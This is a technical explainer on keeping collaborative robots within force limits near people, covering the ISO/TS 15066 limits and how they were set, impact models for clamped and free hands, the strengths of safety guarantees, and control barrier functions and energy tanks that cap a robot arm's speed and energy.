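# Hard safety constraints and learned penalties for keeping robots within force limits near people

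## What is a force limit near people, and what would it mean to guarantee it?

A force limit is an upper bound on how hard a robot may press or strike a human body. Traditional industrial robots work behind fences and seldom need one. Collaborative robots, or cobots, share a workspace with people, and some of their tasks require touching someone. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies one such task, in which a robot arm takes a small object, such as a screw, from a person's open palm. The gripper will probably touch the hand as it closes, so a rule against all contact would not work. The robot needs a limit on how much contact is acceptable and a way to enforce that limit.

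Engineers use two families of methods for the second part. In the first, software called a safety filter checks each command while the robot runs and changes it if it would break a limit. The second penalises violations during training until the robot's learned behaviour mostly avoids them. People describe both as "safe", but they can mean very different things by it. The promises can differ in strength and in the quantity they concern, which is often not the force on the person.

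### Force, torque and the two phases of a collision

Contact force is the force between robot and person at the point of touch, in newtons (N). Joint torque is the turning force that a motor applies at one of the robot's joints, in newton-metres (N·m). To press with 140 N on a hand half a metre away, a joint must supply 70 N·m. The same torque would press with 280 N at a quarter of a metre. So the contact force that a torque cap allows depends on the robot's posture. In a fast collision, the cap may not limit the force at all, because a moving arm carries momentum and will hit hard even if its motors stop applying torque just before impact.

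A collision usually has two phases. Transient contact is the brief impact, which the technical specification for collaborative robots limits to half a second. Quasi-static contact is the sustained pressing that can follow. Whether the body part can move away also matters. A palm held out in the air recoils when bumped, but if it is resting on a workbench, the gripper clamps it against the bench. According to *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guidance document from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), clamping of hands and lower arms usually determines how designers must set up the system.

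The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the specification, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016. It distinguishes four modes of collaboration. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space. The newest standards no longer treat this as a separate mode but as a safety function called "monitored standstill", according to *Assessing Safety in Physical Human–Robot Interaction in Industrial Settings* (Samarathunga, Valori and colleagues, 2025). In hand guiding, a person leads the arm by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps a minimum distance from people. In power and force limiting, a moving robot may touch a person as long as force and pressure stay below set values. Taking a screw from a person's palm belongs in this last mode, the only one in which contact can occur according to Robotiq's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*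 (2016), an industry guide based on interviews with committee members.

### Where the numbers come from

The force limit for the hand is 140 N in quasi-static contact and doubles to 280 N in transient contact. The limit for the face is 65 N and is not doubled for transient contact. DGUV's table, which ISO adopted, lists these figures along with pressure limits of 190 to 300 N/cm² for different spots on the hand. DGUV also assigns the hand a stiffness of 75 N/mm, meaning that it takes 75 N to compress it by a millimetre. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the specification's parameters, with the same force and stiffness for the hand, and adds an effective mass of 0.6 kg, which is the mass with which the hand resists a blow.

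According to DGUV, the pressure limits come from a study it commissioned at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a small angular plunger slowly against 100 adults at 29 places on the body and recorded when pressure turned into pain. DGUV says the force limits, including the 140 N for the hand, come from a survey of 180 literature sources on injuries. They are meant to stay below the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard ranking of injury severity. The doubling for transient contact rests on two older papers. The usual account, including Robotiq's, instead traces both the force and the pressure limits to the Mainz study.

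DGUV reports that the Mainz pressure limits sit at the third quartile of the pain thresholds in the study, so three quarters of the subjects had already felt pain at or below the limit. That is an odd place to put a limit meant to prevent pain, but the pain is slight, and injury begins at roughly three times the load, according to early findings cited in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022).

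Behrens and colleagues call most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 preliminary and set out to replace them. They tested 112 people with a hand-cranked device that squeezed slowly and a pendulum that struck. Each tool had a soft, blunt head 30 mm across and a hard, semi-sharp one 14 mm wide. They then computed new limits at the same third quartile, for a workforce that is 70% male. Women's thresholds were lower at many places on the body, including the palm. The old and new limits for the palm are as follows.

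| Load on the palm | ISO/TS 15066 | Behrens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt, slow squeeze | 140 N | 150 N |
| Blunt, impact | 280 N | 330 N |
| Semi-sharp, slow squeeze | 260 N/cm² | 60 N/cm² |
| Semi-sharp, impact | 520 N/cm² | 280 N/cm² |

The forces agree rather well, which is reassuring for a number that began as a literature estimate, but the pressures do not. For a slow squeeze with a hard edge, the standard permits more than four times the pressure that Behrens and colleagues would. Their figure comes from only 11 people, so it deserves some caution, but they also found an apparent inconsistency in the Mainz data. The Mainz team reported pain thresholds of 335 N/cm² and 36 N at the abdomen, but on soft tissue, a pressure that high should take about ten times that force.

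The size of the tool pressed against the body affects the force at which pain begins. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed square plungers of three sizes against the arms of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began on average at 20 N with the 7 mm plunger, 64 N with the 14 mm one and 32 N with the 24 mm one. They had not expected the middle size to have the highest threshold, and they leave the mechanism to further work. The Mainz study and most of its successors used the 14 mm plunger, which would give the highest pain thresholds of the three sizes if the result holds up in larger groups.

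The force that causes pain also varies from person to person. Han and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 men and found average forces at pain onset between about 24 N and 107 N depending on the body part, with wide variation between individuals. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), an impact trial with 37 subjects, compares its results with earlier ones and attributes the considerable variation to different contact conditions. Samarathunga and colleagues reviewed fifteen years of such research and object that it relies on controlled laboratory contacts and does too little about age, gender and physical condition, so one general threshold may fail to protect more vulnerable people.

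None of this has changed the official limits yet. ISO revised its main standard for industrial robot systems as ISO 10218-2:2025 and put the limits for power and force limiting into Annex M unchanged, according to a critical review of these constraints by Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. The revision does, however, use "collaborative" to describe only a particular application of a robot, no longer the robot itself. The standard excludes medical and healthcare uses, service robots and consumer products (ISO, 2025), so it doesn't cover a robot that helps a patient dress, even though that robot regularly touches people.

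Some researchers choose a stricter limit. Mulkana and colleagues set theirs for the palm at 50 N, as a threshold of discomfort. When a paper reports that a robot "stayed within the safe force limit", the reader has to check which limit it used. Even a perfect controller can only guarantee that the force stays under a given number of newtons. Whether that force hurts is an empirical question, and the answer is still changing.

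### From energy to force

A controller cannot easily limit an impact force directly, because a sensor registers the peak only after it has happened. It can instead limit the robot's speed before impact. ISO/TS 15066 relates speed to force through a simple model, which Zanella and colleagues derive step by step.

Start with a clamped hand. Treat it as a spring of stiffness $K$ whose far end cannot move. Compressing it by a distance $x$ takes a force $F = Kx$ and stores an energy $T = \tfrac{1}{2}Kx^2$. Eliminating $x$ gives

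$$F = \sqrt{2KT}.$$

Suppose the robot transfers 0.49 joules (J) to a hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. Then $F = \sqrt{2 \times 75{,}000 \times 0.49} \approx 271$ N, and the tissue compresses by about 3.6 mm. This force is just under the transient limit of 280 N but almost double the quasi-static limit of 140 N. Under DGUV's interpretation, the contact could still be acceptable, because a brief peak at the start of a clamping incident only has to respect the transient limit, but the robot would have to reduce the force quickly. Zanella and colleagues recommend using the quasi-static limit wherever clamping is possible. That would lower the allowed energy to 0.13 J, because energy grows with the square of force.

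A free hand takes less of the blow because it moves away. Let the robot arrive at speed $v_0$ with an effective mass $m_R$ and meet a hand of mass $m_H$ at rest. The tissue is at its most compressed when both move at the same speed, and conservation of momentum fixes that speed at $v_* = m_R v_0/(m_R+m_H)$. Subtract the kinetic energy at that instant from the energy at the start, and what is left has gone into the tissue:

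$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu\, v_0^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. Substituting $T$ into the spring formula gives a peak force of $F = v_0\sqrt{K\mu}$, so the highest permissible speed is $F_{\max}/\sqrt{K\mu}$. In clamping, $m_H$ is effectively infinite, so $\mu$ equals the robot's whole effective mass.

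The force on a hand depends heavily on whether it is clamped or free. Zanella and colleagues use a Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm with an effective mass of 5.545 kg under the standard's rule. If the arm hits a clamped hand with 0.49 J of kinetic energy, at about 0.42 m/s, the force is the 271 N given earlier. A free hand of 0.6 kg absorbs only a tenth of that energy, which reduces the force to about 85 N.

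The most serious fault the review finds in ISO/TS 15066 is its treatment of clamping. Where clamping is possible, the standard uses the lower quasi-static force limit but leaves the hand's 0.6 kg in the formula, as if the hand could still recoil. For the Panda and a limit of 140 N, this gives a maximum speed of about 0.69 m/s. If the hand is stuck against a bench, the same model predicts a peak force of nearly 450 N at that speed. The formula for a clamped hand would limit the speed to about 0.22 m/s. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the standard's approach may underestimate the risk in such cases, and they find the largest gaps at the neck, arms and hands, where the effective mass is small.

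Other critics think the standard is too strict. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the standard's speed limit severely conservative for two main reasons. The first is that its rule for the robot's effective mass adds the payload to half the mass of the moving parts, whatever the arm's posture. The second is that it assumes a fully inelastic collision, with no rebound, while real collisions fall between fully elastic and fully inelastic.

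Zanella and colleagues agree that the robot's reflected mass, the mass it presents at the contact point, depends on posture and direction, and that the simple rule usually overstates it. But in some configurations the rule understates it, which makes the speed limit too high. They disagree about rebound, and their argument seems right. The force peaks at maximum compression, so whether the bodies then bounce apart cannot change the peak.

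Conservative assumptions slow the robot down, and most of the slowdown comes from what the robot doesn't know. If it cannot tell which body part it may hit, it has to assume the face, the most sensitive region in the standard. For the Panda, the review puts the resulting limit at 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if clamping is also possible. For contact with the hand alone, a robot that allows for clamping and uses the rough mass rule can move at only 14% of the speed permitted in free contact for a robot with full knowledge.

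The model also assumes that no outside force acts during the impact, so it ignores motors that keep pushing. An arm can slowly approach a trapped hand with almost no kinetic energy and then squeeze it as hard as its torque allows, and the energy formula doesn't account for that squeeze. Zanella and colleagues note that sustained contact has received little attention in the standards generally. Energy also doesn't determine how much a contact hurts. The same energy is painful through a needle and barely noticeable through a foam ball, which is why pressure has its own limits.

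### Four strengths of claim

Defining a guarantee requires four terms from control theory. The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as joint positions, joint speeds and the position of the hand. The command is what the controller sends to the motors at each instant, such as a speed or torque. A disturbance is any influence on the motion that the controller does not set, such as a hand that jerks upward or a payload heavier than expected. A policy is the rule that turns observations into commands, and in recent work it is usually a trained neural network.

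The strongest claim is that the limit holds at every instant, for every disturbance in a stated set. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) formalizes this for a set of states by requiring that some policy exist that keeps the system inside the set for all time, whatever the disturbances do within their bounds. Bounds that are too wide make the robot so careful that it can hardly work, but if they are too narrow, real disturbances can exceed them, and then the proof no longer applies. No sensible bound covers everything. Zanella and colleagues give the example of a person who runs into a stationary robot, where the force depends on the person's speed and no command to the motors would have prevented the collision.

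A worst-case guarantee about one quantity also limits another only if the assumptions linking them hold. Suppose a controller provably never lets the arm's kinetic energy exceed 0.49 J. This keeps the contact force to at most 271 N if the hand is no stiffer than 75 N/mm and the motors stop pushing on contact. If the hand were twice as stiff, the peak force would be 383 N, even though the energy stayed within its limit.

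A weaker claim is that the limit holds with at least a stated probability. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey that ranks safety guarantees in three levels (hard, probabilistic and soft), treats the hard constraint as the special case in which the probability is one. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) points out that many methods guarantee each constraint at each time step with high probability, which does not guarantee safety over the whole operation. A robot that decides 100 times a second takes 1,000 steps in ten seconds. If each step is safe with probability 99.9% and the steps are independent, the chance of no violation in those ten seconds is about 37%. Without independence, the simplest bound adds up the risks of the steps, and 1,000 risks of one in a thousand add up to one, so the bound guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing 99.9% for the whole ten seconds with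 this bound would require a failure probability of at most one in a million at each step.

Another kind of guarantee concerns the average. The designer assigns a cost to violations and requires the expected total cost to stay below a budget. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), such formulations are particularly common in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from rewards, and they provide average guarantees instead of strict ones. A robot can therefore meet its budget and still commit a severe violation. Suppose the cost is the number of newtons above the limit, and the budget is an average of 1 N per handover. A robot that performs 399 gentle handovers and exceeds the limit by 400 N in one more has met its budget exactly. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) places methods on a continuum from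 hard to soft, and recommends the hard end where a single violation would be catastrophic. The word "continuum" is a little misleading, though, because lowering the budget doesn't turn an average guarantee into a worst-case one unless the budget reaches zero.

The weakest claim is that violations were rare in tests. It is also the most common, since anyone with a robot or a simulator can make it. Its advantage over a proof is that a test on a real robot includes the friction, delays and soft tissue that a model may get wrong. However, by a standard statistical rule of thumb, if $n$ independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Three hundred handovers without a violation are therefore compatible with a rate of one violation per hundred. Even that calculation assumes that future handovers resemble the tested ones, with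 the same gripper, similar people, and hands no more likely to be resting on a table.

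## How does a control barrier function cap a robot's speed and energy?

A control barrier function is a tool for proving that a robot will never break a limit, provided the robot behaves like its model. It restricts how quickly the robot may approach that limit. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) gives the definition that later work on robot arms builds on, although its own examples are cars keeping their distance and staying in lane. Near people, engineers mostly use the method to limit speed or kinetic energy, because a controller can act on both before contact.

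### A condition on the command

Write the robot's state as $x$ and the command as $u$. The method applies to dynamics of the form

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which the state changes. The term $f(x)$ is the change that would happen without any command, and $g(x)$ determines how strongly the command acts. Such dynamics are affine in the command, meaning that doubling $u$ doubles its contribution. An arm driven by joint torques has this form. Its accelerations depend on posture and speed in complicated ways, but on the torques only linearly.

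Next, choose a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive exactly where the robot respects the limit. For a speed limit of 0.5 m/s, $h = 0.5 - v$ would do. The states with $h \ge 0$ form the safe set. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available command satisfies

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number per second. So $h$ may fall, but no faster than $\alpha$ times its current value. (The general definition replaces $\alpha h$ with any strictly increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero.)

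This condition keeps the robot in the safe set. If $h$ falls as fast as the condition allows, it follows $h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero without crossing it. If $h$ falls more slowly, it stays above that curve. Ames and colleagues prove the same result by considering the boundary, where $h = 0$ and the condition becomes $\dot{h} \ge 0$, so $h$ cannot decrease. By Nagumo's theorem, a system that starts in such a set never leaves it. This property is called forward invariance.

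Some earlier barrier methods required $\dot{h} \ge 0$ everywhere, which Ames and colleagues consider too restrictive inside the safe set. With $h = 0.5 - v$, a robot at rest could never speed up under this requirement.

Usually many commands satisfy the condition. A safety filter picks the one nearest to the command $u_{\text{des}}$ that the controller or policy wanted:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

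Because the dynamics are affine in $u$, the constraint is linear in $u$. The filter therefore solves a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step. If the desired command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. The proof does not depend on where $u_{\text{des}}$ comes from, so an unverified neural network can supply it.

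### Half a joule for a 4 kg mass

Take a mass $m$ that slides along a line at speed $v$ while a motor pushes it with a force $F$. To cap its kinetic energy at $E_{\max}$, set

$$h = E_{\max} - \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2.$$

Kinetic energy grows at the rate $Fv$, which is the power the motor feeds in. Hence $\dot{h} = -Fv$, and the barrier condition becomes

$$Fv \le \alpha\left(E_{\max} - \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2\right).$$

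The power fed in may not exceed $\alpha$ times the unused part of the energy budget.

Let the mass be 4 kg, the energy budget 0.5 J and $\alpha$ 10 per second. The spring formula $F = \sqrt{2KT}$ gives a force of about 274 N on a clamped hand at 0.5 J, just under the transient limit. The condition then allows the following forces.

| Speed | Unused energy | Power allowed | Forward force allowed |
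|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.48 J | 4.8 W | 48 N |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.42 J | 4.2 W | 21 N |
| 0.4 m/s | 0.18 J | 1.8 W | 4.5 N |
| 0.5 m/s | 0 J | 0 W | 0 N |

If the controller commands a 20 N push, the filter allows it at 0.2 m/s but reduces it to 4.5 N at 0.4 m/s. Above 0.5 m/s the right-hand side turns negative and the motor has to brake. A mass that starts from rest and is always pushed with the largest force the filter allows reaches about 0.4 m/s after a tenth of a second, then approaches 0.5 m/s more slowly. A larger $\alpha$ lets the mass get closer to the limit before the filter intervenes.

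The condition places no limit on a stationary robot, because the left-hand side is zero at $v = 0$ whatever the force. The filter therefore does not prevent the robot from slowly squeezing a trapped hand. Preventing that requires a barrier on the contact force itself.

In *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024) apply the energy barrier to a whole arm. The kinetic energy becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\dot{q}^\top D(q)\,\dot{q}$, where $\dot{q}$ lists the joint speeds and the inertia matrix $D(q)$ describes how the arm's mass resists acceleration in posture $q$. The condition still compares power with unused energy, and the Coriolis terms, which couple the motions of the joints, cancel out. Califano and colleagues also prove that the filter's correction can only remove mechanical energy from the arm, whatever the original controller does.

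Califano and colleagues tested the filter on a Franka Emika Panda that accepted torque commands 1,000 times a second. In one test, they shifted the arm's target back and forth by 40 cm. The arm's kinetic energy reached 2.3 J without the filter but stayed within the 1 J limit with it. In another test, they tied the gripper down with a string, let the controller pull until the tension reached 50 N, and released the string, much as if the robot had slipped off a surface it was pressing. The release produced about 1.7 J of kinetic energy without the filter. The filter removed the excess, but the energy briefly exceeded the limit when $\alpha$ was set to 50. They attribute this to motors that could not follow the torque commands quickly enough. At lower values of $\alpha$, the energy stayed well below the limit.

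### What the proof assumes

The brief overshoot after the string's release does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the motors deliver exactly the commanded torque. The proof covers a real robot only as far as its assumptions hold. The robot must also start inside the safe set, which is usually easy to arrange by starting from rest.

The filter's model has to match the real dynamics. If the 4 kg mass picks up a 1 kg part that the model leaves out, the filter computes an energy of 0.5 J at 0.5 m/s, but the true energy is 0.625 J. The filter also needs accurate measurements of the state, and measured joint speeds are noisy. Califano and colleagues handled this noise by discarding jumps in measured speed that would imply an acceleration more than 20% above the robot's documented maximum.

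The condition must hold at every instant, but a computer updates the command only at intervals. At 0.04 m/s, the sliding mass is far below its energy limit, and the condition allows a force of 124 N. If the filter updates every millisecond, the mass reaches only about 0.07 m/s before the next update. If the filter updates every sixtieth of a second, as it would with a 60 Hz camera in the loop, the same force takes the mass to 0.56 m/s and 0.62 J, which exceeds the limit even though the model is accurate.

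The quadratic program must also have a solution. With the energy barrier, it always has one if the motors can brake as hard as necessary, but real motors have torque limits.

The last requirement is to choose $h$ so that the command appears in $\dot{h}$, because otherwise the filter has nothing to adjust. Torque directly affects how quickly speed changes, so speed and energy barriers work on a torque-controlled arm. But torque affects distance only through speed, so an $h$ that depends on distance alone fails. Ames and colleagues construct substitute functions for such cases, but warn that the construction may fail when commands are limited.

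### When a person pushes the arm

So far the motor has been the only source of energy. A person who pushes the arm in its direction of motion adds a power $P_{\text{ext}}$, and the rate of change becomes $\dot{h} = -Fv - P_{\text{ext}}$. If the filter ignores the push and enforces only $Fv \le \alpha h$, then

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h - P_{\text{ext}}.$$

At $h = 0$ this no longer prevents $h$ from decreasing. For pushes of at most $P_{\max}$, the proof guarantees only that the kinetic energy stays below $E_{\max} + P_{\max}/\alpha$. This bound is an example of a more general result in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016), which replaces the safe set with a somewhat larger one when disturbances act.

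For the 4 kg mass, a steady 2 W raises the energy bound by 0.2 J, from 0.5 to 0.7 J. At 0.7 J the mass moves at 0.59 m/s, and a push of 3.4 N is enough to deliver 2 W at that speed. A clamped hand in the way would receive a peak force of about 324 N, which exceeds the transient limit of 280 N. The designer can compensate by setting the filter's limit to 0.3 J, so that the worst case is again 0.5 J, or by raising $\alpha$ to 50, which cuts the overshoot to 0.04 J. Both options still require a bound on the power a person can supply, because a 25 W shove would double the original 0.5 J limit even at $\alpha = 50$.

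Califano and colleagues checked this relation by adding a virtual push of constant power to the arm's motor commands. The excess energy at steady state grew in proportion to the power, with a slope close to $1/\alpha$, as predicted. A low $\alpha$ is therefore cautious when nobody touches the arm but allows more excess energy when somebody pushes it. A high $\alpha$ resists pushes better but may require torque to change faster than the motors can manage.

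They also pushed the arm by hand, with an energy limit of 0.3 J. The ordinary filter reduced the excess energy, and a version that estimated the person's push from the robot's own sensors brought the energy close to the limit. The energy still briefly exceeded the limit, which they blame on the poor estimate.

If the robot exceeds its energy limit, the energy barrier remains well defined and makes the motors brake. An older barrier combines kinetic energy with a limit on position, and its control law is not well defined outside the safe set. *Safe, Passive Control for Mechanical Systems with Application to Physical Human-Robot Interactions* (2020) warns that this law may itself become dangerous if a person's push takes the robot out of the set.

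### Which mass belongs in the energy

A person struck by a gripper is struck by part of the arm behind it as well. The right mass for the energy of a blow is therefore the reflected mass. For a posture $q$ and a direction given by the unit vector $n$, it is

$$m_n(q) = \left(n^\top J(q)\,M^{-1}(q)\,J^\top(q)\,n\right)^{-1},$$

where $M(q)$ is the inertia matrix (written $D(q)$ above) and $J(q)$ is the Jacobian, which converts joint speeds into the velocity of the contact point. In words, the formula gives the force on the contact point divided by the acceleration it causes in that direction.

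The simplest arm is a uniform rod hinged at one end. Its free end has a reflected mass of one third of the rod's mass when it moves sideways, so a 9 kg rod with a 1 kg gripper at the tip has a reflected mass of 3 + 1 = 4 kg there. If a designer puts only the gripper's 1 kg into the energy term, the filter allows 1 m/s because it computes 0.5 J at that speed, but the actual impact energy is 2 J. The force on a clamped hand would be about 548 N, twice the intended value.

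Califano and colleagues limit the kinetic energy of the whole arm, so they don't have to choose a direction. This energy is at least as large as the energy behind a blow at any one point, which makes the limit conservative, but it also includes motion away from the person. They are working on a version that limits only the energy the arm could transfer in chosen directions. Zanella and colleagues point out that an unknown payload, friction or flexibility in the arm can make the computed reflected mass wrong, so that version would depend more heavily on the model.

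For a known mass, an energy limit is equivalent to a speed limit, but the two differ when posture changes the mass. If the 4 kg arm folds so that it presents only 2 kg, a half-joule limit allows 0.71 m/s, whereas a fixed speed limit has to suit the heaviest posture. This may be why *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) calls energy constraints generally less conservative than force or velocity constraints.

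### Energy tanks

An energy tank is a virtual store that limits how much energy the controller can add to the robot. The controller subtracts every joule it feeds into the robot from the tank, and when the tank is empty, it can add no more. If the tank starts with 0.5 J and the robot starts from rest, the motors alone can never bring the robot's kinetic energy above 0.5 J.

The tank tracks the total energy the controller has used, whereas the barrier limits only the kinetic energy at each moment. If the 4 kg mass accelerates to 0.5 m/s and then brakes to a stop, the barrier allows it to accelerate again, but a basic tank would be empty and the robot could not continue the task. Some designs refill the tank with energy that the robot loses to damping, but then the tank's initial energy is no longer the limit. Zanella and colleagues describe one such design, in which the tank must start below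 the safe threshold by the amount of energy that the controller's virtual springs can store.

Engineers originally introduced energy tanks to ensure passivity, which means that a robot cannot generate an unbounded amount of energy. A passive robot remains stable in contact with any passive environment, even an unknown one. But a tank that starts with a huge amount of energy also preserves passivity, and it will practically never intervene. A passive robot can also release a dangerous amount of stored energy very quickly, so Zanella and colleagues call it a common misconception that passivity amounts to safety. The energy barrier's correction only removes energy, so it keeps a passive controller passive without a tank.

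The rate of energy flow also matters, and some tanks have "valves" that cap the power. The barrier condition already limits the power the motor can feed in to $\alpha E_{\max}$, or 5 W in the example. According to Zanella and colleagues, a hybrid that places barrier functions on the tank itself can strictly enforce a cap on either energy or power, but not both at once. They think this complicates any check against ISO/TS 15066.

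Tanks can account for a person's push, which the plain barrier does not. One framework in their review includes the push's energy in the tank's energy balance, so the controller has to respond to it. The framework can also change the energy limit depending on which body region is closest.

### Speed limits that depend on distance

A robot that always moves slowly enough for safe contact wastes time when nobody is near. *A control barrier function approach for maximizing performance* (Ferraguti, Bertuletti and colleagues, 2020) uses a barrier to apply the ISO/TS 15066 speed limit only when contact is close. It describes the situation by the distance $d$ between the gripper and a body part and the speed $v$ at which they approach each other.

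They allow $v$ up to the robot's maximum at large distances. Closer in, the robot must be able to stop within the remaining gap $d$, so $v \le \sqrt{2 a_{\max} d}$, where $a_{\max}$ is its greatest deceleration. Near contact, the limit stops falling at $F_{\max}/\sqrt{K\mu}$, the speed the specification permits. With their values for a human arm (60 N, 40,000 N/m and 2 kg) and a 10 kg robot, this speed is about 0.23 m/s.

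The resulting region has corners, but a barrier function must have a smooth derivative. Ferraguti and colleagues therefore cover the region with 100 overlapping ellipses and build $h$ from one smooth bump over each. They recompute the shape at every control step because the robot's maximum speed and deceleration towards the person depend on its posture. A quadratic program then finds joint accelerations close to those the controller requested.

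In Ferraguti and colleagues' experiment with a UR5 arm and a depth camera, the robot exceeded the contact speed limit for short periods while a person's arm was still far enough away. They report no percentage for the speed gained. For illustration, a robot that can decelerate at 5 m/s² could approach at 1 m/s from 10 cm away, over four times the contact limit. In simulation, with $\alpha = 15$, the robot could touch the obstacle at close to the permitted speed. In the real experiment they used the more cautious $\alpha = 1$, and the approach ended mainly because the person pulled the hand back. The experiment showed the filter regulating speed but did not confirm the force of an actual collision.

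Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues, in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, pursue the same goal without a barrier function. Their speed limit is

$$v \le \frac{d}{T_s} + \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{K m_R}},$$

where $T_s$ is the robot's stopping time and $m_R$ is its reflected mass, computed from posture. The second term is the limit for a clamped body part. For an upper arm with a force limit of 150 N and a stiffness of 30 N/mm, a 14 kg robot may touch at about 0.23 m/s. If it needs half a second to stop, it may approach at 0.43 m/s from 10 cm away. Separation monitoring alone would allow 0.2 m/s there.

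The system uses a camera to detect the person's body and assigns each visible point the force limit and stiffness of its body region. An algorithm checks these points against the whole length of each robot link and slows the planned motion by a common factor until every point on the arm is within the limit. The robot therefore stays on its path, whereas a barrier's quadratic program can make it swerve. The calculation takes about 120 ms, which the stopping time must include, and the tested version treats the person as still or slow-moving.

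Lucci and colleagues report that the gripper approached people 20% faster on average than under separation monitoring alone and 460% faster than under force limiting alone. Their ABB YuMi already met the recommended force limits at full speed, so they cut those limits to 10% of their values to make them restrict the robot. That cut reduces speed most under force limiting alone, so the 460% figure would probably be much smaller for a robot that needs the ordinary limits. The three test runs were also similar but not identical.

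When contact is the purpose of the movement, a barrier can control how it begins. Rull Trinidad (2025), in *Enabling Safe Robotic Contact*, a master's thesis at Delft, sets $h = v_{\text{ref}}(d) - v$ with

$$v_{\text{ref}}(d) = v_{\max} + \frac{v_{\max}}{1 - e^{-\lambda d_0}}\left(e^{\lambda d} - 1\right).$$

At the surface, where $d = 0$, the reference speed is $v_{\max}$. It continues to fall as the tool sinks in and reaches zero at the greatest permitted depth, $d_0$. The number $\lambda$ sets how steep the curve is. With $v_{\max} = 0.05$ m/s, $d_0 = 0.1$ m and $\lambda = 10$ per metre, the tool may move at about 0.19 m/s when it is 10 cm above the surface.

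Rull Trinidad simulated a Panda pushing a probe straight down into a soft growing medium for plants. The uncorrected controller exceeded the limits on contact speed and depth, while the filter kept to both for every parameter setting in those vertical runs. But in a diagonal movement, the probe made contact 1.5 mm/s too fast. The thesis assumes that distance and speed are measured accurately and that the material offers almost no resistance. A hand does resist, so only the result for speed at first touch applies to a person. The designer would still have to derive $v_{\max}$ from a force limit.

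### Predicting where the person will be

Separation monitoring tries to avoid contact with a moving robot, which makes it sensitive to what the person does next. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses an industrial version as a baseline, in which the person is assumed to walk towards the robot at a constant 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 0.15 s to react and brakes at 2.5 m/s², so from 1 m/s it travels 0.35 m before it stops. In that time, the person would cover 0.88 m. With a required gap of 0.25 m, the robot may move at 1 m/s only if the person is at least 1.48 m away.

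Parma and colleagues replace the fixed assumption with the person's measured speed and acceleration. At each step, they calculate how close the robot and the person would get if the robot braked immediately, and set $h$ to that distance minus the required gap. Their Method I controller corrects accelerations much as Ferraguti and colleagues do. Method II can also slow the robot along its path and keeps it inside a narrow tube around that path. They compared both with the baseline in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, using recorded human movements.

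| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41 | 100% |
| Method I | 994 | 62.9% |
| Method II | 789 | 92.9% |

The baseline was stopped or nearly stopped most of the time. Method I worked fastest but missed over a third of its waypoints, and its evasive movements took it into the operator's workspace. Method II completed about a fifth fewer laps than Method I but reduced the mean path error by 63%, from 3.8 to 1.4 cm. On a real UR10e arm, the reduction was smaller, from 2.3 to 1.1 cm.

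Parma and colleagues conclude that the framework mathematically guarantees safety, but their recording from the real robot shows $h$ dropping below zero at times when a person moved quickly towards the arm. Often the robot was already retreating, but in some intervals it was still moving towards the person because it could not reverse fast enough. The guarantee therefore holds only if the person accelerates as predicted and the robot can brake in time. As a fallback, the robot brakes as hard as its motors allow when the program has no solution. Parma and colleagues also suggest requiring a larger gap to allow for prediction errors, which would lose some of the speed that the prediction gained.

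## Can a controller limit the contact force itself?

Barriers on speed and energy limit the contact force only through a model of the collision. A more direct approach would be to measure the force and have the controller keep it below 140 N. This can work when the force rises slowly, as in a gradual squeeze, but in an impact the force usually peaks before the motors can reduce it much.

### How quickly an impact peaks

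In the spring model behind ISO/TS 15066, the force after first touch follows a sine curve:

$$F(t) = v_0\sqrt{K\mu}\,\sin\!\left(t\sqrt{K/\mu}\right), \qquad t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{K}}.$$

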